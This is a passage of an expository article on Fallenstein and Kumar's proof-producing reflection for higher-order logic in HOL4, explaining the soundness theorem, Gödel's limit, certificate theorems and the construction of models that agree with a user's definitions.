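# Proof-producing reflection for higher-order logic, and its use for model polymorphism

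## Higher-order logic described inside itself, and what it cannot prove about itself

Proof-producing reflection lets a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, establish one statement at a time that what is provable in a logic is also true. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes automation of this kind for HOL4, a prover that works in higher-order logic (HOL). Given a statement, the automation returns a theorem that if a formal proof of the statement exists in HOL, then the statement holds. This requires an extra assumption, that a very large type exists. Using a hierarchy of such assumptions and a technique called model polymorphism, Fallenstein and Kumar also obtained a reflection theorem that stays usable each time a system replaces itself with a new version.

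Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the theory behind reliable AI systems. Kumar worked at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory and was also a MIRI research associate, according to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the result.

### A typed logic and a small kernel

HOL descends from Alonzo Church's simple type theory. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues recount in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* that Mike Gordon turned Church's theory into the logic of a working prover and added type variables in the style of Robin Milner.

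Every expression of the logic, or *term*, has exactly one *type*, which determines the kind of thing it denotes. The primitive types are bool, the type of truth values, and ind, an infinite type of otherwise unspecified "individuals". For any types σ and τ, there is a type σ → τ of functions from σ to τ. A term is a variable, a constant, an application of a function to an argument (f x), or an abstraction (λx. t, the function that takes x to t). A formula is a term of type bool.

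The logic is "higher-order" because variables can range over functions and predicates as well as numbers. Even "for all" is an ordinary constant that applies to a predicate. In Harrison's *HOL Light*, ∀ is the function λP. P = (λx. T). This means that a predicate P holds of everything when P equals the function that always returns true.

A *type variable*, such as α, stands for an arbitrary type. Equality has the type α → α → bool, so the same constant can compare numbers, truth values or functions. A theorem that contains α remains a theorem when any type replaces α. Type variables matter more here than in most uses of HOL because the universe of sets in which HOL will be interpreted enters the construction as a type variable.

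Proofs produce *sequents*, written Γ ⊢ p: the formula p follows from the set of hypotheses Γ. HOL Light, Harrison's prover, has ten primitive rules for deriving them. The rule TRANS, for example, takes Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u and yields Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u. Three axioms complete the core:

- extensionality: (λx. f x) = f;
- choice: an operator ε picks, for any predicate that something satisfies, a thing that satisfies it;
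- infinity: some function from ind to ind is one-to-one without reaching every element of ind.

Users introduce everything else by definition. They define a new constant c with the theorem ⊢ c = t, and a new type by using a predicate to select elements of an existing type, after proving that at least one element satisfies it. The type of natural numbers, num, and the successor function, Suc, are defined this way. The meaning of nearly every statement a user cares about therefore depends on earlier definitions, so a formal account of HOL without definitions would be of little use for reflection.

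The rules for definitions need care, because a bad rule can make the logic inconsistent. Harrison mentions in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that early versions of HOL allowed a constant's definition to contain type variables that did not appear in the constant's own type. Suppose a user defines a truth value c by c = (∃x y:α. x ≠ y), which means that the type α has at least two elements. Instantiating α with bool gives c = T, and instantiating it with a one-element type gives c = F, so T = F.

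The prover's architecture protects users from most other mistakes. In HOL Light, a theorem is an object of a special type, thm, and only the ten rules, the axioms and the two principles of definition can create such objects. The kernel that implements them is about 400 lines of OCaml. Automation built on top of the kernel, however complex, cannot produce a false theorem unless the kernel itself is faulty. A bug in the automation can only cause an error or produce a theorem other than the one the user wanted. HOL4 follows the same design, and Fallenstein and Kumar's program is automation of this sort, so HOL4's kernel checks each reflection theorem the program produces.

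### Inner HOL and outer HOL

Reasoning in HOL about what HOL can prove requires HOL in two roles. Fallenstein and Kumar call the logic they work in *outer HOL*, and the formal description of HOL as a mathematical object within it *inner HOL*. Outer HOL is the logic of HOL4, and inner HOL is the logic of HOL Light, which has a simpler set of rules. The two provers have different inference systems, but each can translate the other's proofs.

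Take the term Suc x, where x is a variable for a natural number. In outer HOL this term denotes a number, one more than x. Its counterpart in inner HOL is a syntax tree:

`Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "x" Num)`

`Comb` marks an application (a "combination"), `Const` a constant with its name and type, and `Var` a variable with its name and type. `Fun Num Num` describes the type num → num. The tree is also an object of outer HOL, but it belongs to a datatype of terms, whereas Suc x is a number. One can therefore add 3 to Suc x but not to the tree, though one can count the tree's nodes or check whether it contains the name "Suc". *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar 2016) uses the established terms for this contrast: a *shallow embedding* takes its meaning from the surrounding logic, whereas a *deep embedding* is syntax that must be given a meaning explicitly.

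The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the syntax tree of φ. Quotation, the step from φ to ⌜φ⌝, cannot be a HOL function, because a HOL function must give equal results for equal arguments. Suc 0 and 1 are equal numbers, but their syntax trees differ. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote quotation as a program in ML, the language in which users program HOL4. The program walks over the outer term and builds the tree.

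Inner provability is an ordinary outer-HOL relation on such trees. Kumar and colleagues write it `(thy, hs) |- c`, which means that the formula c has a derivation from the hypotheses hs in the theory *thy*. Its definition has one clause for each of HOL Light's ten rules and another that makes every axiom of the theory derivable. A *theory* consists of a signature and a set of axioms. In practice it comes from a *context*, a list of updates in the order a user made them, each adding a type, constant, axiom, type definition or constant definition. The symbol ⊢ marks what has been proved in HOL4, while `|-` is a relation that one can reason about in HOL4, and assume or refute for a particular tree.

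### What an inner statement means

Trees and derivations say nothing yet about truth. Kumar and colleagues supplied a meaning in set theory, following the standard informal account by Andrew Pitts. They did not choose a particular collection of sets. They took a type variable, µ in Fallenstein and Kumar's notation, to stand for whatever type contains the sets, together with a membership relation mem of type µ → µ → bool, and they listed the properties that mem must have:

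- two sets with the same members are equal (extensionality);
- any property picks out a subset of a given set (separation);
- every set has a power set, the set of all its subsets;
- every set of sets has a union;
- any two sets form a pair.

The predicate is_set_theory combines these five properties, while the existence of an infinite set is a separate condition. *HOL with Definitions*, the 2014 conference paper by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues behind the longer article, explains why. HOL cannot define a universe with all six properties, since it would then prove its own consistency. It can define one with the first five by taking the natural numbers as the sets and making n a member of m when the nth binary digit of m, counting from 0 on the right, is 1. Then 0 is the empty set, 1 is the set whose only member is 0, and 5, which is 101 in binary, has the members 0 and 2. All five properties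 hold in this universe, so they do not contradict one another, but every set in it is finite.

A type denotes a non-empty set, and a term denotes an element of its type's set. The set for bool has two elements, True and False. The set for σ → τ contains every set-theoretic function from the set for σ to the set for τ, where a function is a set of argument–value pairs. The sets must be non-empty because the choice operator ε yields a term of every type, and that term must denote an element of the type's set.

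A function, termsem, computes the meaning of a term by recursion over its tree. Besides the membership relation it needs three pieces of information:

- the *signature* s, which records how many arguments each type operator takes and what type each constant has;
- the *interpretation* i, which assigns a meaning to each type operator and each constant;
- the *valuation* v, which assigns a non-empty set to each type variable and an element of the right set to each term variable.

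The recursion on ⌜Suc x⌝ has two leaves. The meaning of the constant comes from i, the meaning of the variable comes from v, and the meaning of the whole term is the first applied to the second. If i sends "Suc" to the set of pairs that matches each number with the next, and v sends "x" to the set that stands for 3, the result is the set that stands for 4. But termsem also allows i to send "Suc" to the doubling function, and the result is then the set that stands for 6. If a constant has type variables in its type, its interpretation also takes a list of sets, one for each type variable, because equality on truth values and equality on numbers are different sets of pairs.

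The theory constrains the interpretation. An interpretation is a *model* of a theory if it treats bool, functions and equality in the standard way and makes all the theory's axioms true, including the theorem that each definition introduces. Once a theory contains the definition of Suc, no model of it can interpret Suc as the doubling function. Models can still differ, because the term εn. T, "some number or other", has a value in every model but the axioms of HOL do not determine which. A sequent is *valid*, written `(thy, hs) |= c`, if c is true whenever all of hs are, in every model of the theory and under every valuation.

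### The soundness theorem

Harrison took the first large step in 2006. He formalised HOL Light's logic in HOL Light itself and proved it correct against a set-theoretic meaning, but he left out the rules for defining constants and types, and treated "and", "for all" and the rest as fixed abbreviations. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the formalisation in HOL4 with contexts and definitions included. Their main theorem is

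⊢ is_set_theory mem ⇒ (thy, hs) |- c ⇒ (thy, hs) |= c

Every sequent that inner HOL can derive is true in all models of its theory. The proof goes by induction on the derivation, with a case for each rule. The case for the rule that derives "q" from "p = q" and "p" is short, since in any model where p and q denote the same truth value and p denotes True, q also denotes True. Substitution takes far more effort. In the term λx:bool. x:α, the inner x has a different type from the bound one and is therefore a different variable, so the term denotes a function that ignores its argument. Carelessly replacing α by bool turns it into λx:bool. x:bool, the identity function. A correct rule must rename the bound variable first, and Harrison reports that almost all the implementation bugs ever found in HOL provers involved such renaming.

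A second theorem shows that if a theory has a model, then after any valid definition of a type or constant, the model can be extended to the enlarged theory. A new type can denote the subset that its predicate picks out, which is not empty because the definition comes with a proof that the predicate has at least one instance. A new constant can denote whatever the term in its definition denotes. Axioms added on their own have no such guarantee, because a user can add a false one.

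The soundness theorem assumes that µ and mem satisfy the five set-theoretic properties. It does not assume an infinite set or assert that any model exists. If a theory had no models, every sequent, including a contradiction, would count as valid for it, and the soundness theorem would still hold. Showing that a theory is consistent therefore also requires exhibiting a model. For the full logic with its axiom of infinity, Kumar and colleagues could do so only under the added condition that µ contains an infinite set.

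Kumar and colleagues use HOL4 to prove the soundness of a logic of its own kind. They defend this against the suspicion of circularity by comparing it to proving the soundness of first-order logic inside a first-order set theory, which textbooks do without controversy. A flaw in HOL4's kernel could in principle have let a false soundness theorem through, but they point out that others can export the proofs and check them in a different program. Readers must still trust some checker, though it need not be HOL4.

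### Reflection and Gödel's limit

A *reflection principle* is a theorem of the form "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ". In the notation above, with an empty list of hypotheses:

(thy, []) |- ⌜φ⌝ ⇒ φ

The left side concerns a syntax tree and the existence of a derivation. The right side is φ itself, which may be about numbers, programs, or anything else. Since quotation is not a HOL function, no single theorem can have this form for all φ, and each φ needs its own theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore built a program to generate these theorems.

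Such a theorem is useful when the inner proof of φ is not yet available. Anyone who already has the proof could replay it step by step in outer HOL and obtain φ directly. But suppose a program will accept a proof next year, from a source unknown today, and act on the conclusion. To show now that the program will behave well, one must show that any statement whose proof its checker accepts is true. The same problem arises for a self-replacing system that requires a safety proof from its successor.

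Let φ be the false proposition F, which HOL defines as ∀p. p, "every proposition holds". The reflection principle for F is "if ⌜F⌝ is provable, then F". Since F is false, this is equivalent to "⌜F⌝ is not provable", which means that the logic is consistent, because every formula follows from F by substituting it for p. If inner HOL is an exact copy of the logic in use, a proof in HOL of the reflection principle for every φ would therefore give a proof in HOL that HOL is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, rules this out, because a consistent system that can express a modest amount of arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. A logic that proved all its own reflection principles would therefore be inconsistent and would prove every formula.

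If φ is a theorem of HOL, then HOL can also prove the instance "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ", because it can already prove the conclusion. Löb's theorem, which strengthens Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, shows that these are the only instances a system can prove about its own provability.

So an outer logic that proves reflection for all of inner HOL must assume something that HOL alone cannot prove. Harrison, who had met the same limit, proved in ordinary HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent, and in HOL with an extra axiom that full HOL is consistent. The difference comes from the size of the types. Without the axiom of infinity, ind can denote a set with one element, so every type built from ind, bool and functions is finite, and any infinite set is large enough to contain them all. With the axiom, ind is infinite, ind → bool is larger, (ind → bool) → bool is larger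 again, and so on. A universe for inner HOL must be larger than every type in that sequence, and HOL cannot prove that anything so large exists. Harrison's extra axiom states that there is a size greater than that of the natural numbers such that any set below that size has a power set also below it. This is a modest assumption by the standards of set theory, and he points out that the usual Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms already imply it.

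Fallenstein and Kumar assume more than this, a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is a size that neither unions nor power sets of smaller sets can reach. They acknowledge that this is more than a model of HOL strictly needs. They state the assumption as a hypothesis in each theorem instead of adding an axiom to the prover, so the final result reads "if a type this large exists, then, if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, φ". An inner proof of φ may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL and the definitions in the context, not the large type. The outer reasoner therefore always needs one more assumption than the reasoner whose proofs it trusts, and a system meant to trust a long line of successors would face this gap at every step.

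Kumar and colleagues' soundness theorem provides half of the remaining argument by showing that if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, it is true in every model of its theory. But truth in a model is a fact about sets in µ, whereas φ is about outer HOL's own numbers, functions and user-defined constants. If εn. T denotes 7 in the model but equals 12 in outer HOL, a true inner sentence about εn. T may correspond to a false outer one. Because soundness covers every model, it is enough to find one in which every type and constant in φ has the same meaning as it does outside. In that model, ⌜φ⌝ is true exactly when φ is. The soundness theorem already existed when Fallenstein and Kumar began, and most of their work went into constructing such a model and proving, for each statement a user supplies, that the inner and outer meanings agree.

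## Proving that a term and its formal copy mean the same

The term Suc x denotes a number. Its syntax tree ⌜Suc x⌝ denotes an element of µ, which termsem computes from a signature s, an interpretation i and a valuation v. HOL permits an equation only between terms of the same type, so nobody can directly equate a number with an element of µ. A function from num to µ closes this gap by sending each number to the set that stands for it. The claim to prove is then

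termsem s i v ⌜Suc x⌝ = the set that stands for Suc x

Fallenstein and Kumar call such a theorem a *certificate theorem* for the term. When the term is a formula φ, its certificate theorem provides the link between ⌜φ⌝ and φ that the soundness theorem lacks. Proving certificate theorems automatically requires a way to map the objects of each outer type into µ, and a program that derives the equation for any term a user supplies.

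### One map for almost every type

A map for a single type is easy to write. The usual coding of the numbers, for example, sends 0 to the empty set and each later number to the set of codes of the numbers before it. But a user's theory may contain dozens of types, and the automation would need a coding for each, including types not yet defined. Fallenstein and Kumar instead define one polymorphic constant, to_inner, without fixing a coding, and require only that it copy each type faithfully.

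Their condition on a function f from an outer type α to µ is

wf_to_inner f ⇔ ∃x. BIJ f U(:α) {a | mem a x}

Here U(:α) is HOL4's notation for the collection of all objects of type α, and {a | mem a x} is the collection of members of the set x. The condition means that, for some set x in µ, f is a bijection from α to the members of x, so each member is the image of exactly one object of type α.

The function f must send different numbers to different sets, because otherwise the inner equation between two different numbers could be true while the outer one was false. Every member of x must be the image of some number, because otherwise the inner "for all numbers" would also range over the extra members, and an inner statement could be false when its outer counterpart was true. The images must also form a set in µ, because a type in inner HOL denotes such a set, and some collections of elements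 of µ are too large to form one.

Many functions usually satisfy the condition. For a type with three elements, any three-member set x will do, and each such x allows six bijections. HOL's choice operator ε picks one:

to_inner ty = tag ty ∘ (εf. wf_to_inner f)

The argument ty is the syntax tree of the type, such as Num. Only the function tag uses it, to label each set with its type so that objects of different types are never represented by the same set. HOL does not determine which bijection ε returns, so one cannot prove, for example, that to_inner Num 0 is the empty set.

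This loses nothing that matters for reflection, because inner HOL has no symbol for membership in µ. Its formulas can refer to the elements of num only through constants such as 0 and Suc, and the meanings of those constants will come from the same map. Since ε is an ordinary HOL function, to_inner Num denotes the same map wherever it occurs.

ε returns a function even when no function satisfies the condition, so the definition of to_inner does not by itself guarantee that the condition holds. A theorem that uses to_inner at the type num therefore needs the assumption wf_to_inner (to_inner Num) until someone proves it.

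Once a map ina is known to be well-formed, it has an inverse, ina⁻¹, which leads from µ back to the outer type. The notation range ina stands for the set whose members are the images, that is, the x of the condition. Two equations then hold:

- ina⁻¹ (ina x) = x for every x of the outer type;
- ina (ina⁻¹ a) = a for every member a of range ina.

### Why µ has no copy inside itself

No map from µ to µ satisfies the condition, by an argument in the style of Russell's paradox. Suppose f were such a map, a bijection between all of µ and the members of some set x. Each member a of x is then the image of a set, f⁻¹ a, and a either belongs to that set or does not. The separation property picks out a subset of x for any property of its members, so µ contains the set

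R = the members a of x that do not belong to f⁻¹ a

Since R is in µ, f R is a member of x. By the definition of R, f R belongs to R exactly when it does not belong to f⁻¹ (f R). But f⁻¹ (f R) is R, so this is a contradiction.

Types built from µ fail for the same reason. The type µ → bool is larger than µ, and the type of lists over µ contains a copy of µ in its one-element lists. Choosing a larger µ does not help, because the type to be copied grows with it. A large enough µ does have room for a copy of any type that does not involve µ. If a user's statement contains a type variable α, the certificate theorem assumes that α has a copy in µ. That assumption is satisfiable except when α is µ itself.

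The restriction excludes statements about the semantics. The types of mem and termsem mention µ, so the automation cannot produce a satisfiable certificate for a statement about termsem over the same µ. Statements about provability are unaffected, because the definition of `|-` refers to syntax trees, which consist of strings and lists, and not to sets in µ. A statement that some formula has a proof is thus as suitable an input as a statement about numbers.

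### The maps for truth values and functions

The type bool and the function types cannot use an arbitrary bijection, because the semantics of inner HOL fixes their meanings. An arbitrary map could send Suc to a set that contained no pairs, and applying that set to an argument would make no sense. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore define a specific map for each case. For truth values it is

bool_to_inner b = if b then True else False

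The b on the left is an outer truth value, T or F, whereas True and False are elements of µ. For functions the map depends on a map ina for the argument type and a map inb for the result type:

fun_to_inner ina inb f = Abstract (range ina) (range inb) (λm. inb (f (ina⁻¹ m)))

Kumar and colleagues define Abstract s t g as the graph of the function g from s to t, which is the set of pairs (m, g m) for m in s.

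Negation, of type bool → bool, shows why the formula contains an inverse. The graph needs a function that takes elements of µ to elements of µ, but negation accepts only outer truth values, and "¬ True" is not even a well-typed term. The formula therefore takes each argument out of µ, applies the outer function, and sends the result back:

- for the argument True, bool_to_inner⁻¹ gives T, negation gives F, and bool_to_inner gives False;
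- for the argument False, bool_to_inner⁻¹ gives F, negation gives T, and bool_to_inner gives True.

The image of negation is the set {(True, False), (False, True)}. The image of Suc is an infinite set of pairs, each containing the set that stands for a number and the set that stands for the next number.

The type bool → bool has four elements: the identity, negation, and the two constant functions. fun_to_inner maps them to four different sets of pairs. There are exactly four set-theoretic functions from {True, False} to itself, so fun_to_inner is a bijection in this case.

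In general, fun_to_inner ina inb is well-formed whenever ina and inb are. Every outer function has a graph in µ because the separation property applies to any HOL predicate on the members of a set, even one that no formula of set theory can express. Conversely, every set-theoretic function a from range ina to range inb is the image of the outer function λy. inb⁻¹ (a ' (ina y)), where a ' m is the result of applying a to m. Fallenstein and Kumar prove well-formedness for bool and for function types once, so a certificate theorem needs no separate assumption about either.

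For longer types the maps nest. Addition has the type num → num → num, because HOL treats it as a function that takes a number and returns another function. Its image is

fun_to_inner (to_inner Num) (fun_to_inner (to_inner Num) (to_inner Num)) (+)

### Building a certificate from the leaves up

The ML program first quotes the input term. It then works from the term's smallest parts up to the whole, proving for each part a theorem of the form "under these assumptions, the meaning of the quoted part is the image of the part". The signature, interpretation and valuation remain variables throughout. For Suc x, the program proceeds as follows.

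1. At the constant Suc, termsem looks up the meaning in the interpretation i. The program adds the assumptions that the signature gives "Suc" the type num → num and that i assigns it fun_to_inner (to_inner Num) (to_inner Num) Suc. Under these assumptions ⌜Suc⌝ denotes the image of Suc.
2. At the variable x, termsem looks up the meaning in the valuation v. The program adds the assumption that v sends "x" to to_inner Num x.
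3. Both parts involve the type num. The program adds the assumptions that the signature lists num as a type, that i assigns it the set range (to_inner Num), and that to_inner Num is well-formed.
4. At the application, the program combines the theorems for Suc and x into one for Suc x.

The last step uses a general rule. If the tree ftm denotes the image of a function f, the tree xtm denotes the image of an object x, and the maps for the argument and result types are well-formed, then the application of ftm to xtm denotes the image of f x. In symbols,

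wf_to_inner ina ∧ wf_to_inner inb ∧ termsem s i v ftm = fun_to_inner ina inb f ∧ termsem s i v xtm = ina x ⇒ termsem s i v (Comb ftm xtm) = inb (f x)

The proof is a short calculation:

- By the definition of termsem, the meaning of Comb ftm xtm is the meaning of ftm applied to the meaning of xtm.
- By the two assumptions about meanings, this is fun_to_inner ina inb f ' ina x.
- Applying the graph of a function gives the value of the function, so this is inb (f (ina⁻¹ (ina x))).
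- The inverse cancels, which leaves inb (f x).

The assumption about ina justifies the cancellation. It also implies that ina x is in range ina, so the graph has a pair for it. The assumption about inb implies that the result is in range inb.

For Suc (Suc x), the program applies the rule once more, with f as Suc and the argument as Suc x. It adds no new assumptions, because it has already processed Suc, x and num. The number of assumptions therefore grows with the number of distinct constants, types and variables in a term, so a long formula that reuses a few of these needs few assumptions.

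Equality is inner HOL's one primitive constant, and for every type its meaning is fixed as equality between elements of µ. The certificate requires ina x and ina y to be the same set exactly when x and y are the same object. This holds because ina maps different objects to different sets.

A polymorphic outer constant can require several assumptions. The length function on lists, for example, has the type α list → num. If a term applies it to a list of truth values, termsem finds that bool has replaced α and looks up the meaning of "length" for the set {True, False}. If the same term also applies it to a list of numbers, termsem looks up "length" for range (to_inner Num), which is a different set-theoretic function. The program adds a separate assumption for each function. MIRI reports that the work ran into difficulties that were not obvious from earlier theory, and that the most important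 came from HOL's polymorphism.

### What abstraction needs in addition

An abstraction such as λx. Suc x denotes the set of pairs (m, b), where m ranges over the set for x's type and b is the meaning of the body when x has the value m. To show that this set of pairs is the image of the outer function, the program has to prove two more things.

The meaning of the abstraction uses the sets that the semantics assigns to the types ⌜num⌝ and ⌜num⌝, those of the argument and the result, whereas fun_to_inner uses range ina and range inb. The program must prove that these are the same sets. It does so with a second recursive algorithm, which works on types:

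- for bool, the set {True, False} is range bool_to_inner;
- for a base type such as num, the program assumes that the interpretation assigns it range (to_inner Num);
- for a function type, the set of all functions from range ina to range inb is range (fun_to_inner ina inb).

The theorem about the body must also hold for every value of the bound variable. The certificate for Suc x holds under the assumption that the valuation sends "x" to to_inner Num x. Inside the abstraction, termsem replaces the value of "x" by m. Every m in range (to_inner Num) is to_inner Num n for exactly one number n, so the assumption holds with n in place of x, and the body denotes to_inner Num (Suc n). The abstraction therefore consists of the pairs (to_inner Num n, to_inner Num (Suc n)) for every n, which are exactly the pairs of the image of Suc. The result needs no assumption about "x", since x is no longer free.

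These cases suffice for every term, because HOL has no others. A statement such as ∀n. P n needs no rule of its own, since ∀ is a constant applied to the abstraction λn. P n. For a formula φ, the process ends with

termsem s i v ⌜φ⌝ = bool_to_inner φ

The right side is True exactly when φ holds.

### The certificate theorem for Suc x

For the running example, the theorem's conclusion is termsem s i v ⌜Suc x⌝ = to_inner Num (Suc x), which holds under five kinds of assumption.

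1. *The setting.* The predicate good_context, applied to mem, s and i, combines the five set-theoretic properties of mem with basic conditions on s and i. Among these is the condition that the signature gives equality its correct type.
2. *Well-formed maps.* The theorem assumes wf_to_inner (to_inner Num). There is one such assumption for each base type in the term, where a base type is a type variable or a type formed with any operator other than bool and →.
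3. *The signature.* It must give "Suc" the type Fun Num Num and list "num" as a type operator with no arguments. This ensures that the names in the tree have the same types and numbers of arguments as their outer counterparts.
4. *The interpretation.* It must assign range (to_inner Num) to "num" and fun_to_inner (to_inner Num) (to_inner Num) Suc to "Suc".
5. *The valuation.* It must send the inner variable, which consists of the name "x" and the type Num, to to_inner Num x.

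In the last assumption, "x" is a string inside a syntax tree, while x is an ordinary HOL variable that ranges over numbers. If x is 3, the valuation must map "x" to the set that represents 3. An interpretation that assigns doubling to "Suc" violates the fourth assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem does not mention proofs. It states that if the inner and outer meanings agree on every constant, type and variable in a term, they agree on the whole term. This is the easier half of the problem. The certificate is useful only if some s, i and v satisfy the assumptions and i is also a model of the user's theory, because the soundness theorem applies only to models. In a second stage, Fallenstein and Kumar construct such s, i and v and prove nearly all the assumptions.

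### Why nobody has to trust the program

Fallenstein and Kumar's automation, including the second stage, consists of around 1,800 lines of ML, which they did not verify. It is proof-producing, meaning that for each input it derives the certificate theorem through HOL4's kernel, from the definitions and from general rules such as the one for application. Programmers can combine the kernel's inference steps in any way without endangering the logic, as Slind notes in *The HOL-4 Trust Story* (2010). By contrast, a program that only printed "⌜φ⌝ means φ" would have to be free of errors before anyone could rely on its output.

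Suppose a bug made the program quote the x in Suc x as a variable of type bool. The theorem for x would then involve bool_to_inner, while the theorem for Suc requires an argument mapped by to_inner Num. The application rule could not combine them, and the program would stop with an error. Another bug might make the program quote Suc x as ⌜Suc y⌝. The program could then return a correct theorem about that tree, with an assumption that the valuation gives "y" the value to_inner Num x. A user who expected ⌜Suc x⌝ would see the wrong tree in the theorem's statement.

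The drawback is that the program must run again for each new term, and no theorem guarantees that it will succeed. Users also depend on the kernel and on the definitions that occur in the theorems they use. However, the final reflection theorem contains the relation `|-`, the quoted formula and the formula itself, but neither termsem nor to_inner. A reader can therefore ignore the arbitrary choice in to_inner, which matters only inside the proof.

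### The same method in a translator from HOL to ML

Fallenstein and Kumar note that their algorithm strongly resembles an earlier one in Myreen and Owens's *Proof-producing translation of higher-order logic into pure and stateful ML* (2014). Users of theorem provers often define an algorithm as a HOL function, prove it correct, and then print it as program code. Harrison called this last step "a glaring leap of faith", because HOL functions and code have very different kinds of meaning. Myreen and Owens replaced the printing with a translation into CakeML, a subset of Standard ML whose behaviour they defined formally in HOL4. Each run proves a certificate theorem that the code computes the HOL function. For the term n + 5, the translator proves theorems about n and 5 and joins them with a lemma about addition. The result is that if the code variable n evaluates to a representation of the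 integer n, then the code n+5 evaluates to a representation of n + 5. Their rule for application has the same form as the one above. If one piece of code represents the function f and another represents x, then the first applied to the second represents f x.

Myreen and Owens link each HOL object to its counterpart by a relation, whereas Fallenstein and Kumar use a map. A relation allows one object to have several representations. For example, fn n => n+5 and fn n => 5+n both represent the same HOL function. Myreen and Owens need no inverse map, because their definition for functions covers every argument together with every value that represents it. Inner HOL could not allow several representations, because its equality applies to functions, and two different sets for one function would make a true equation false. CakeML cannot test functions for equality, so Myreen and Owens's translator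 attaches a side condition to each equality test. It also adds conditions where code would fail, for example that n is not 0 in 5 div n, and it covers only the part of HOL that resembles a programming language. Fallenstein and Kumar's map for functions needs no such limits, because the graph of a function from one set in µ to another is itself a set in µ, whether or not any program could compute the function.

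The other main difference is in how the two programs handle defined constants. To translate a function such as gcd (greatest common divisor), Myreen and Owens's program must translate its definition into code. Because gcd calls itself, the program needs a theorem about gcd before it has finished translating it, so it assumes the theorem and later removes the assumption by induction. Fallenstein and Kumar's program ignores the definition and treats gcd exactly as it treats Suc, by making assumptions about the type and meaning of the name. The definition matters only when one has to find an interpretation that satisfies those assumptions and makes the user's definitions true.

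## Building a model that agrees with the user's own definitions

A certificate theorem holds for any signature s, interpretation i and valuation v that satisfy its assumptions. To combine it with the soundness theorem, Fallenstein and Kumar's program must supply a particular s, i and v, prove that they satisfy the assumptions, and show that i is a model of the user's theory.

Kumar and colleagues had already proved that any theory built by definitions from HOL's base context has a model, provided that µ contains an infinite set. But that model can differ from outer HOL wherever the axioms leave a choice. Even the sets for types can differ, because their proof interprets a new type as a subset of the set for an older type, whereas a certificate requires that set to be the range of to_inner. Fallenstein and Kumar's program starts from the models this theorem provides and changes them in finitely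 many places.

### The user's context in inner HOL

HOL4 does not normally keep an explicit list of the definitions that led to its current state, so the user of the automation has to write one, with the help of some tools that Fallenstein and Kumar supply. Although HOL4 lets a user define the same name again, the list must be a single sequence in which every new name is fresh, because an inner context has that form.

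The following context, with simplified names, extends HOL's base context with the natural numbers and then with a predicate Safe. In Fallenstein and Kumar's example, Safe is a placeholder for any two-place predicate.

1. *step* and *start* are a function from ind to ind and an individual. The user introduces them together by the property that step is one-to-one and never returns start.
2. *isnum* is a predicate on individuals. It holds of r if r has every property that start has and that passes from each x to step x.
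3. *num* is the type that isnum selects from ind. It comes with two functions, abs from ind to num and rep from num to ind.
4. 0 = abs start.
5. Suc = λn. abs (step (rep n)).
6. Safe = λt v. ¬(v = Suc t).

Each update adds axioms to the inner theory. An ordinary definition adds its defining equation. The first update is a *constant specification*, which adds only the stated property, after a proof that some objects have it. The type definition adds two axioms:

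- abs (rep a) = a
- isnum r = (rep (abs r) = r)

Converting a number to an individual and back thus returns the same number. Converting an individual to a number and back returns the same individual exactly when that individual satisfies isnum.

The program computes the signature from the finished context, and the certificate's assumptions about names, types and numbers of arguments follow by looking them up.

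Mistakes in the context cannot produce a false theorem. If the user wrote v = Suc t in the inner definition of Safe, the run would fail, because the program would need the corresponding outer equation to show that the interpretation is a model, and that equation is false. If the user declared Safe as a new constant and left out its definition, the run would succeed. But inner HOL could then derive almost nothing specific to Safe, so a theorem about what it can derive would be of little use.

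### Constraining one update at a time

The program starts with a model of the base context and extends it for each of the user's updates in order. At each update, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues provides a model of the larger theory that agrees with the previous model on all older names. The program then overrides this model wherever a certificate requires a particular meaning. Fallenstein and Kumar call these requirements *constraints*. For example, "Suc" must denote the image of the outer Suc.

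The program finds the constraints it needs by working backwards from the input term. If the term contains Safe, the program must constrain Safe and also Suc, which appears in the definition of Safe, and so on down to the base context. This process ends because a definition can use only names from earlier in the list.

Overriding the newest names does not affect older axioms, because the meaning of a term depends only on the names that occur in it, and no older axiom contains a newer name. The program therefore has to check only the axioms of the latest update.

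This convenience depends on later definitions leaving the meaning of earlier constants and types unchanged. Isabelle/HOL, another prover in the family, allows a constant to have several definitions for non-overlapping types, and a later definition can change the meaning of an earlier constant or type. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020), in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, extended Kumar and colleagues' formalisation to this case. They could not build their model update by update, so they had to define one interpretation for the whole context at once. The proof script for this construction is around 5,500 lines long.

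### Why the result is still a model

Overriding a name carelessly, such as by interpreting "Suc" as the doubling function, can produce an interpretation that is not a model. The program avoids this by overriding names only with the images of their outer counterparts, and it proves on each run that the axioms of each update remain true.

Let ax be an axiom of the latest update. Its outer counterpart is a theorem of HOL4, since the user made the same definition there. The program runs the certificate algorithm on ax and obtains

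termsem s i v ⌜ax⌝ = bool_to_inner ax

The certificate's assumptions are easy to prove because the program has given the names in ax the required meanings. Since ax is a theorem, the right side equals True, so ⌜ax⌝ is true in the constrained interpretation.

An axiom must be true under every valuation, including those that the program did not construct. For example, in the axiom abs (rep a) = a, where a is a variable for a number, any valuation maps a to some member of range (to_inner Num), and this member is the image of exactly one number n. The certificate for abs (rep n) = n then applies, and the outer theorem covers every n.

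The argument works even when the specification of an outer constant does not determine its value. In HOL4, step is specified to be one-to-one and never return start, but many functions on ind have this property. Kumar and colleagues' theorem would supply some inner function with the property, but it might not match the outer step. The constraint replaces that function with the image of the outer step. The only axiom about step is the property itself, and the certificate shows that the image has it.

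An interpretation must also assign each constant a member of the set for its type. The image of Suc meets this condition because to_inner Num is well-formed, which makes the graph of Suc a set-theoretic function from range (to_inner Num) to itself.

### Polymorphic constants and type tags

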